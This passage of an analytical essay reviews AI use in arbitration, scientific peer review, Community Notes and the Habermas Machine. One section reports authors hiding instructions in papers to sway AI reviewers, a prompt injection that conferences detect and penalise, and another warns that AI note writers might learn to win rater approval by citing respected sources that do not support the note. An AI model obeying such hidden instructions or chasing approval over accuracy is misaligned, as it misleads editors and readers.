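Disclosure and a right to object would help customers more, especially if AI arbitration spreads beyond disputes between businesses. The American Arbitration Association expects to extend its tool eventually to consumer and employment disputes. The association is already the predominant provider of consumer arbitration in the United States, according to NCLC's *Using the AAA's Rules to Defeat Arbitration Requirements*. Two construction firms can negotiate over how to resolve a dispute, but a customer who opens an account online normally has to accept the company's terms or go elsewhere, and is unlikely to know which model tends to favour companies.

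The Association's current rules don't require it to tell the parties which model drafted their award, or to warn them when it changes the model. A company with thousands of disputes could notice from its own results that a new version was more favourable to it, while a customer with one dispute would have no way to tell. To make the customer's consent more meaningful, the Association could publish how often each side wins under each version, and let people choose a human-written decision after the dispute has begun.

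## AI reviewers in scientific peer review

Scientific journals and conferences, like arbitrators, make decisions based on written submissions, but they handle far more of them. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to several experts, usually unpaid, who report on its errors and importance. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. These decisions help other scientists choose what to read, and universities rely on them when they hire and promote people.

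Peer review also depends on researchers reviewing other people's papers in return for having their own reviewed. This worked tolerably well when a paper took months to write. Suppose each researcher writes two papers a year and every paper needs four reviews. Each researcher then has to write eight reviews a year, which takes 40 hours at five hours a review. If AI lets everyone write six papers a year, that rises to 120 hours, unless AI also speeds up the reading.

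*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AI is probably not the only cause, since the field has also grown. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received about twice as many papers for its 2026 conference as for the previous one, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that much of the reviewing falls to graduate students and other early-career researchers, who have good reason to want to automate it.

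Most of the evidence on AI reviewing comes from conferences like these, where a paper counts as a full publication. Their reviewers know AI unusually well, so the results may not apply to history or medicine.

### AI comments on human reviews

In the most cautious arrangement, AI comments on the human reviews and people judge the paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this arrangement at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

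An AI system could send a reviewer private suggestions about an hour after they submitted a review. Two copies of an AI model checked the review for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and rude remarks. A third copy merged their lists, a fourth removed mistaken or petty suggestions, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of AI models from Meta. After the system sent feedback that the paper already included results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

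The trial covered 44,831 reviews and selected about half of them at random. Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received suggestions, and most of the others didn't need any. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4 percent of the reviews in the control group. The other effects were smaller:

| Average outcome | Control group | Selected for feedback |
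|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Length of the authors' reply, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Length of the reviewer's response to that reply, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. Thakkar and colleagues also report that reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words on average, but they chose to revise and may already have been more conscientious. The 14-word difference between the randomised groups is a fairer estimate of the effect of offering feedback.

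To check whether the revised reviews were better and not just longer, two researchers compared 100 of them with the originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. However, these reviews came from people who had followed more than 60 percent of the suggestions. The suggestions seem to help reviewers who follow them, but nearly three quarters of those who received them changed nothing of substance.

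This arrangement keeps accountability simple because the reviewer decides what to change and the authors see only the reviewer's text. It is also cheap, at around 50 cents a review. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed the reviewers and found tensions as well as benefits. They want such tools to protect reviewers' expertise and sense of responsibility.

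### An AI review beside the human ones

AAAI gave AI a larger role at its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote a clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating the computing.

The system examined each paper in five stages: its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The review contained no score or recommendation. Each paper still had at least two human reviewers, and senior committee members decided which papers went on to a second phase, where more people reviewed them.

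AAAI surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that respondents hadn't considered. On the other three criteria, respondents found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

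Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. The people who responded may not be typical. Authors rated the AI's advantages higher than committee members did, but they submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews.

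Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers, and the system found 64 percent of them. The same kind of AI model working from a single instruction found 43 percent. The system did best on correctness, at 76 percent, and worst on significance, at 45 percent. They did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, so the test doesn't establish whether the system finds more errors than a person would.

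AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) left every decision to humans and made senior committee members responsible for excluding harmful content. But authors could not respond to any review before the first round of rejections. If the AI misread an equation and a hurried committee member believed it, the authors would discover the mistake only after their paper had been rejected. Just 14 percent of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, which limits the effect of both its mistakes and its correct criticisms.

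AAAI has kept the AI review for its 2027 conference, with a useful change. According to the call for papers, human reviewers will see the AI's review only after submitting their own. Arbitrators who use the American Arbitration Association's tool have no such protection. AAAI authors still can't respond before a first-round rejection.

### Are AI reviews better?

A few months after the AAAI results, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct.

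The biologist Heng Li disputes this reading in a reply, *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). Li objects that one of the judges was an AI, and AI models tend to make similar judgments. The other judges were former editors, who had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer or author would. They could tell whether a review was clear and thorough, but might not notice that it missed a paper's central flaw.

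Journal studies comparing human and AI reviewers have produced conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at BMJ Open in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

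Li's more practical objection is that AI reviews can make too much work for authors. Authors normally have to answer every point in a review, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 for one paper. If each reply takes 20 minutes, answering 30 points takes ten hours, even if only three of them matter. At AAAI, authors didn't have to answer the AI's points, which may be one reason they liked its reviews. Li found no study of AI reviews in an ordinary cycle of review, reply and revision. Li also accepts that authors aren't neutral judges of reviews, because they may prefer whichever one gives them less work.

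The value of a second review also depends on how much it differs from the first. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The text of AI reviews of the same paper was 8.7 percent more similar than the text of human reviews. The AI systems also repeated phrases across papers. For example, Claude used "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers. A conference that replaced three human reviews with three AI reviews could therefore lose much of the benefit of having three.

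Baumann and colleagues also examined 8,015 real submissions that had both human and AI reviews. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher about 82 percent of the time, and the AI scores about 71 percent. This comparison gives human reviewers an advantage, because human committees made the decisions partly on the basis of their scores. The figures therefore measure agreement with the committee rather than which papers were better.

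### Agents as authors and reviewers

At Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, AI agents were the main authors and also reviewed the papers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 253 complete papers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

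The three models had very different standards. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only their favourable results. On the papers that humans also scored, Gemini's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 2.73 points, and GPT-5's by 0.91.

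A generous reviewer does little harm to the ranking if it is equally generous to every paper. Misjudging particular papers is the greater danger. Suppose GPT-5 gives a paper 2, Claude gives it 4 and Gemini gives it 6. The average is 4, so the paper advances even though GPT-5, which was usually closest to the human experts, gave it a low score.

The AI scores alone eliminated 174 papers. No human expert scored them, so any good papers among them stayed rejected, and nobody can tell how many there were. The comparison with human scores covers only papers that passed the AI review.

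Automated checks also flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. This is a sensible use of AI because anyone can verify the result by looking for the source. Judging originality is harder, and some human reviewers found the agents' work technically correct but uncreative. Papers whose authors reported at least 95 percent AI involvement at every stage made up 23.3 percent of submissions but only 14.9 percent of accepted papers. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures are better evidence about the design of the conference than about what agents can do now.

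### MoltJournal's rules

Agents4Science largely kept the familiar format of a conference. Törnberg thinks agents need different rules, partly because they can coordinate in unexpected ways, as a large group of them did in a July 2026 security incident. In November 2026, he set out seven principles for institutions of AI agents and described how a scientific journal could apply them:

| Principle | Application to a journal |
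|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators must supply reviews before they can submit papers |
| Accountable authority | Editors earn their powers, record their reasons and face independent appeals |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge soundness separately from importance |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, model families |
| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and corrections reach later work that relied on the paper |
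| Human direction | People set research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods |
| Adaptation | The journal tests its rules and revises them |

MoltJournal, a journal Törnberg runs for AI agents, applies the first five. Its rules are written in a form that software can read, and a public log records what agents and editors do.

Under the first principle, which Törnberg calls "evaluate-to-publish", operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions. A submission costs credits in proportion to the work of evaluating it. Törnberg doesn't set prices, but suppose an adequate review earns one credit, a short paper costs three and a long paper costs five. One operator's account might look like this:

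| Event | Credits | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Writes six reviews, of which the journal rejects two | +4 | 4 |
| Submits a short paper | −3 | 1 |
| Tries to submit a long paper, but can't afford it | 0 | 1 |
| Writes four more adequate reviews | +4 | 5 |
| Submits the long paper | −5 | 0 |

The operator has supplied eight adequate reviews, as many as its submitted papers need. To submit 1,000 short papers, an operator would first have to supply 3,000 adequate reviews, so a large increase in submissions would come with enough reviews to cover it.

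ICML already has a simpler version for human reviewers. Authors must nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and ICML may reject all of a reviewer's own papers if that reviewer neglects the job.

Under the credit rule, if operators could earn credits only by reviewing, nobody could submit the first paper and there would be nothing to review, so the journal has to give some credits away at the start. But if every new account came with three free credits, one operator could open 100 accounts and submit 100 short papers without reviewing anything. MoltJournal holds lasting operators responsible rather than individual agents, which would prevent this as long as it can tell when two accounts belong to the same operator.

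Törnberg also worries that credits will encourage superficial reviews. Suppose an agent can write a careless review with almost no effort and the journal accepts 60 percent of them. Five careless reviews then earn three credits on average, enough for a short paper. If the journal becomes stricter and accepts only 10 percent, the agent needs about 30 careless reviews, which is still little work for the agent, but the journal has to check them all. Deducting a credit for each rejected review would help, but careless reviewers would still gain credits on average if more than half of their reviews were accepted. Törnberg's own suggestion is to review the reviews, but this requires more of the careful reading that the credits were meant to supply.

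Operators could also agree to approve each other's work. AAAI has a similar problem with human reviewers. For 2027, its matching software will not assign two authors to each other's papers if both asked for the assignment. AAAI will also discourage other pairings in which two authors review each other, and will check any remaining pairs' reviews for suspicious scores (AAAI, 2026). Software can easily find a pair, but a group of ten operators could trade favours without any two of them reviewing each other.

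### Soundness, importance and captured editors

Journals usually judge together whether the evidence supports a paper's claim and whether the claim matters. They may reject a sound experiment as unimportant because it found no benefit from a new drug, and another laboratory may then waste a year repeating it. Törnberg would publish any paper that meets the standard of evidence and use its importance to decide how prominently to display it.

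AI could do more of the checking while people keep control of priorities. The AAAI pilot gives this division some support, since respondents thought AI reviewers were good at finding technical errors and poor at judging novelty. But if agents publish thousands of sound papers a week, few people will read past the highest-ranked ones, and whoever ranks them would have much of the power that editors have now.

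Törnberg wants reviewers to record their verdicts on soundness before seeing anyone else's. Agents4Science used models from three companies as reviewers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.48. Some of that agreement is desirable because competent reviewers should all rate good papers highly. To find out how much comes from shared mistakes, a journal could give the models papers with known errors and count how often all three miss the same one.

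An editor has more power than any single reviewer, and Törnberg worries that a few operators could capture the role. MoltJournal ties editorial authority to past performance, but somebody has to judge that performance. If the first editors give high marks to reviewers who agree with them, those reviewers become the next editors and apply the same standard. An author can appeal, but the appeal will probably fail if it goes to an agent with the same bias. Törnberg accepts that the rules meant to keep editors accountable could become a way to capture the journal.

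He reports no results from MoltJournal yet. He proposes comparing matched groups of agents, which could show whether the credit rule produces better reviews than voluntary reviewing. The comparisons could include papers with planted errors.

### Undisclosed AI reviewing

AI reviewing is already common outside official pilots. Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, examined 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 and classified 21 percent as fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a similar test of the 2022 conference classified nearly all reviews as human. This suggests that the software rarely mistakes ordinary human writing for AI, though it may misclassify a review that a person wrote and an AI polished. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it, so the reviews classified as AI-generated did not necessarily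 break the rules.

ICML 2026 provides better evidence of rule-breaking. It banned some reviewers from using AI at all and let others use it to understand papers and polish their own text. Nobody who strongly preferred the looser rule was assigned to the ban. The organisers marked the submitted files so that text copied from an AI would carry a recognisable trace. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. These reviewers had submitted 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with them.

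This method mainly caught people who copied an AI's text without much editing. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Among those allowed limited use of AI, 36.5 percent admitted at least one forbidden use. Respondents blamed their workload and uncertainty about what was allowed. Some rule-breakers may have avoided the survey or lied, so the true shares could be higher.

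Outcomes differed little between the two rules. Kim and colleagues compared papers and reviewers that ICML had randomly assigned to one rule or the other, and found acceptance rates of 27.0 and 26.5 percent and almost identical scores. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7 percent longer, and the people supervising the reviews rated them slightly higher. Many reviewers broke the ban, so this comparison understates the effect of using AI. It probably doesn't understate it by much, because 91.5 percent of reviewers used AI under the permissive rule, about four times as many as under the ban. We can infer little from this result about letting AI judge a paper, which both rules prohibited.

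AI can also make reviewers too lenient. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences. The main pattern was that AI-assisted reviewers were kinder to weak papers in general, though at first they seemed to favour AI-assisted papers. Reviews written entirely by AI had a narrower range of scores, which makes it harder for an editor to tell good papers from bad ones.

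### Attempts to sway AI reviewers

Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers that a person wouldn't notice but that might lead an AI reviewer to give a favourable review. This is a form of prompt injection, which also affected shopping agents in *Magentic Marketplace*. Agents4Science scanned its submissions for such text, found two attempts, and accepted neither paper. ICML rejects papers that contain hidden instructions, and AAAI can ban their authors for several years.

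Authors can also influence AI reviewers without breaking any rule. When Baumann and colleagues had an AI rewrite papers without adding new science, AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the papers became more alike. A conference can punish authors for hidden instructions, which have no honest purpose, but it can hardly forbid them from improving their prose. If AI scores decided which papers were accepted, authors would have to rewrite their papers to suit the AI or fall behind those who did.

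AAAI keeps scores out of its AI reviews, which removes the easiest target for manipulation. An AI review can still influence the humans who read it, but they also have the paper and can check whether the review's praise is justified.

### The rules in 2026

The main AI conferences have adopted different rules for reviews written in 2026. ICML offered authors and reviewers a choice, NeurIPS restricted AI through its confidentiality rule, and ICLR relies on disclosure, as ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* explains:

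| Conference | Rule |
|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Reviewers follow either a complete ban or a rule that allows help with understanding papers and polishing text. Authors can insist on the ban. |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers may not share papers with AI systems that the conference hasn't approved. |
| AAAI-27 | The conference supplies an AI review without a score. Humans make all decisions. |
| ICLR 2027 | Reviewers may use AI to a limited extent, but must disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves. |

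ICLR's rule addresses the problem that the Quebec court saw when an arbitrator let AI write his reasons. Reviewers must write an assessment first, so that they form an opinion before AI can influence it. Senior committee members can compare this text with the final review, and if the two differ greatly, the reviewer's own papers may be rejected. ICLR forbids reviewers from asking an AI for both versions, but it will have the same difficulty as ICML in detecting this.

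NeurIPS is running an experiment that could lead to better rules. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with an AI they can question freely, or with an AI that guides them through the review. The people who rate the reviews don't know which method produced them. NeurIPS also records the conversations, so it can see whether reviewers ask the AI for explanations or for verdicts.

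AI can also help before review begins. ICML let authors get AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before submitting them. ICML reports that some authors used it to fix gaps in their theory or run new experiments. Authors can ignore bad advice at this stage without persuading an editor that it is wrong, and the conference keeps the feedback separate from its decisions.

### Whether better papers get in

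None of these studies measures whether AI helps conferences accept better papers. The ICLR trial found no significant change in how many papers were accepted, but a conference could accept the same number and choose better ones. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

Human decisions are not a reliable standard of quality. In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment that Thakkar and colleagues cite, two committees reviewed the same papers separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An AI that perfectly predicted one committee's decisions would still have been wrong about the other's about a quarter of the time.

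A conference could learn more by giving AI reviews to a random half of its papers and having experts later re-examine the accepted papers from both halves. Suppose 20 percent of papers accepted without an AI review contain a serious error, and AI reviews reduce this to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the conference would need about 900 accepted papers in each group. ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026, so it is large enough. But at five hours a paper, re-examining 1,800 papers would take 9,000 hours of experts' already scarce time. Using AI for the re-examination would take much less expert time, but it would probably miss many of the errors that the AI reviewers had missed.

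## AI-written fact-check notes and group statements that people vote on

In the peer-review pilots, AI mostly advised experts. In two other systems, AI writes the text and ordinary people judge it. Community Notes, on the social network X, adds short corrections to misleading posts. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a divided group might agree on.

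### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

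An early version selected notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful. A large group with one political outlook could reach that level without any support from the other side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts every rating with a formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

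A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Each rater's or note's viewpoint is a positive or negative number that the software infers from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoint numbers is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The note's helpfulness score is based on the praise that rater leniency and shared viewpoint cannot explain. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

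The software chooses the numbers that best reproduce the real ratings, but it penalizes large numbers. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so when either could explain the ratings, the software attributes them mostly to viewpoint.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have +1. Three notes receive ten ratings each:

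| Note | Ratings | Note's viewpoint | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten right-leaning raters find it helpful | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| B | Five raters from each side find it helpful | 0 | 0.49 |
| C | Five right-leaning raters find it helpful, five left-leaning raters don't | 0.50 | 0 |

Everyone who rated notes A and B praised them, but only B would appear. A's raters are all on one side, and each rated it 0.5 above the mean. The penalty is lowest when five sixths of that 0.5 is attributed to viewpoint. B has raters on both sides, so attributing its praise to viewpoint would raise the predicted ratings on one side but lower them on the other.

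The penalty also makes it hard for a note to succeed with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the current version treats every new note as if it had already received about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note that would score 0.50 with unlimited ratings scores 0.26 after ten and needs 36 to reach 0.40. One more favourable rating from the note's own side can even lower its score, because partisan appeal then better explains the praise.

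The formula seems to work as intended. In a December 2021 survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, respondents found the notes it chose more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In a second survey, people who saw a selected note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post.

However, two sides can agree on a note that other groups reject. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), each of X's scoring models still represents a person's viewpoint with a single number. A note could please both left and right while misdescribing a small religious group, whose objections might hardly affect the score.

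### How an AI writer qualifies

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025, and anyone can build one. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, explain the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

A new AI writer first submits at least 50 practice notes. Software checks that at least 95 percent have working links and at least 98 percent are free of abuse. Another AI model predicts whether raters would find the notes helpful, based on whether they address the post's claim without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later published notes for people to rate.

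Only people rate the published notes, and AI-written notes are labeled as such. A writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes that count. If 100 of a writer's notes count and raters find 14 helpful and 4 unhelpful, with the rest undecided, its hit rate is 10 percent, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20 percent allows 500.

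This rewards writers for predicting which notes people will approve, and gives them a reason to avoid bitterly contested subjects, where even a correct note may never get approval from both sides.

X's users influence which posts the AI writers work on, because posts reach the writers after people request a note or ask something like whether a post is true. The feed with the strongest demand for notes contains about 430 posts a day, and the largest contains about 24,000. A writer must do well on the smaller feeds before it can use the largest one, which includes posts sooner, though a smaller share of them need a note.

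### The first year of AI notes

AI writers' share of all Community Notes rose from 0.2 percent in September 2025 to 12.7 percent in March 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Over those seven months, 18.0 percent of AI notes qualified for display, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes.

That comparison favours AI if AI writers choose easier posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided this problem by comparing 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the human notes, 18.0 percent qualified, compared with 13.1 percent of the AI notes.

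But where both kinds of note appeared on a post, people had usually written theirs first, and the human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, with no significant difference in how many would qualify. Raters of all political leanings rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Raters thus seem to consider AI notes at least as good as human ones, but not twice as good.

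AI has sped up the writing of notes more than their publication, because a note drafted in minutes still needs votes from dozens of volunteers. Purnell found that, among notes that received a verdict, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human-written ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In May 2026, the news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3 percent of all visible notes during the first three weeks of that month. It said they belonged to a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but the main operator turned out to be X itself. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts running X's own software, the Community Writer, produced 55 percent of all notes rated helpful in September and more than 90 percent of all notes that AI writers contributed.

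Miller and colleagues give a detailed picture of the Community Writer for four weeks in June 2026:

| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown to everyone | 52% |
| Views of those notes | 55% |
| Raters' judgements used | 22% |

It was also the first to write on 60 percent of the posts where both it and another writer proposed notes that stayed up. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day grew by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived. If the notes are accurate, that is a considerable public benefit, because earlier studies found that a note substantially reduces a misleading post's spread.

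### Persuasive errors and scarce raters

Before the first AI writer started, several of the system's designers proposed letting AI write notes while only people rated them (Li, De and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). They also warned that AI might learn to write persuasive notes that were wrong, overwhelm the raters, discourage human writers, and make all notes sound alike.

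Persuasive errors are the hardest of these to measure. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on notes that people had found helpful. If raters seldom open the links, such a model could learn to win approval by citing a respected newspaper, whether or not the article supports the note. As partial protection, when a post has pictures or video, another AI compares the post with screenshots of the cited pages and can reject the note.

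Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes were written by people, not AI. The evaluation of the Community Writer measures success mainly by raters' approval, so it can't detect mistakes that the raters also missed. A better test would have fact-checkers take a random sample of AI notes that qualified and check every claim against its source.

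A bad note can also do harm even if raters never approve it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of protests in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on one in a post he later deleted. The article doesn't establish whether AI wrote the note, but AI could make such drafts more common by speeding up writing.

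Sound corrections can also fail to appear. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed. Requiring agreement across political divides makes notes more credible to people who distrust fact-checkers, but it also lets one side block a correction by rejecting it.

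The evidence on overloaded raters is more encouraging. DiResta reports that 88 percent of notes remain undecided, but this share has been fairly stable for three years, so AI writers did not create the problem. Purnell calculated that people supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that qualified and 908 for every human one. The Community Writer saves ratings partly by deleting notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three people have rated them, but this gives the earliest raters a great deal of influence.

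It is less clear whether people will keep taking part. Human writers produced between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during Purnell's study, with no obvious fall as AI output grew. But Indicator cites research showing that requests, notes and ratings declined in the three months after X launched its chatbot, Grok. People who can ask a chatbot about a post may see less reason to write a note or rate someone else's. If raters leave, replacing them with AI would end the human vote on notes.

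Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought community systems could cover far more claims than professionals can, but they worried about bias and uneven quality.

### When people can ask for changes

Since February 2026, X has also let people help revise notes drafted by AI. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok writes a note, and raters suggest improvements. The AI then decides whether to produce a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

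Final versions of the collaborative notes scored significantly higher than first drafts, and notes that went through more rounds of revision generally improved more. But only 1.8 percent of the collaborative notes qualified for display, compared with 14.1 percent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 percent of human ones. They attracted a median of five raters, and a note effectively needs ten to qualify. Most people who rated a first version didn't rate the second. The posts may also have been harder cases, since 76.5 percent of them had no other notes.

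The AI was selective about the advice it took:

| Type of suggestion | Share the AI adopted |
|---|---|
| Criticism of a source | 37.7% |
| Editorial change | 31.3% |
| Objection to using AI | 4% |
| Value judgement | 1.2% |

This is mostly sensible for a fact-check, which should change if a link is wrong but probably not because a reader dislikes the politician involved. The same behavior would be a serious fault in a system meant to help people settle questions of value.

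### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine deals with such questions. Tessler and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people can reason together in public. It works with a small group on a question such as whether to lower the voting age:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. An AI model uses these opinions to write several possible group statements.
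3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, and the software combines the predictions to find the most widely acceptable ones.
4. People rank the statements they receive and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The AI drafts revised statements, and the group judges those as well.

To combine rankings, the system uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five people rank three statements as follows:

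| | Two people | Two people | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | C | B |
| Second choice | B | B | A |
| Third choice | C | A | C |

B has the fewest first choices, but three people prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so B wins. Sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the method then breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest win.

The method is good at finding a compromise when nobody has a majority, but it doesn't protect a minority by itself. If three of the five people rank the same statement first, that statement wins every comparison, whatever the other two think. Community Notes, by contrast, would require support from both sides.

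Any protection for the minority in the Habermas Machine therefore has to come from the drafting. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a paper from early 2026, reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share of the group. Groups also approved of the revised statements more and ended up less divided than they were at the start.

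The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation. People rated the AI's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements. The lead is modest, and the mediators were study participants rather than professionals. The AI's practical advantage is cost, because software can serve thousands of small groups at once and few governments could afford to hire that many mediators.

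Repeating the comparison with newer models, trained mediators and people outside Britain would be useful. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also discusses a study of how information about AI affects people's willingness to take part in deliberation, but that study did not test AI-written statements.

### Should a group have one statement?

Some critics object to the Habermas Machine's goal rather than its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that designing a machine to maximise agreement may rest on a misunderstanding of Habermas. On this view, deliberation is valuable because people freely exchange reasons, and pushing them towards a consensus can interfere with that. Users of the Habermas Machine never have to answer one another directly. Someone who opposes lowering the voting age might accept a carefully worded statement without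 learning why a neighbour supports the change.

Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that the designers make political choices when they decide what to optimise and how to combine opinions. For example, a statement that everyone finds tolerable may be better for a group that has to act together, while a clear account of two opposed positions may be better for a parliament that has to choose between them.

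Other systems keep the disagreement visible. On Polis, people vote on short statements written by other participants, and software groups those who vote alike. Residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky used it in early 2025 to discuss the region's future. Almost 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes, and AI from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise about 4,000 ideas. Residents supplied the ideas, so the AI had less control over what they could vote on, though its summary could still affect which ideas officials noticed.

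Another approach uses AI to produce several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) cites work by Fish and colleagues on guaranteeing that the statements represent people in proportion to their numbers. For instance, if 100 people receive five statements, any 20 who share an opinion should find it reflected in one of them.

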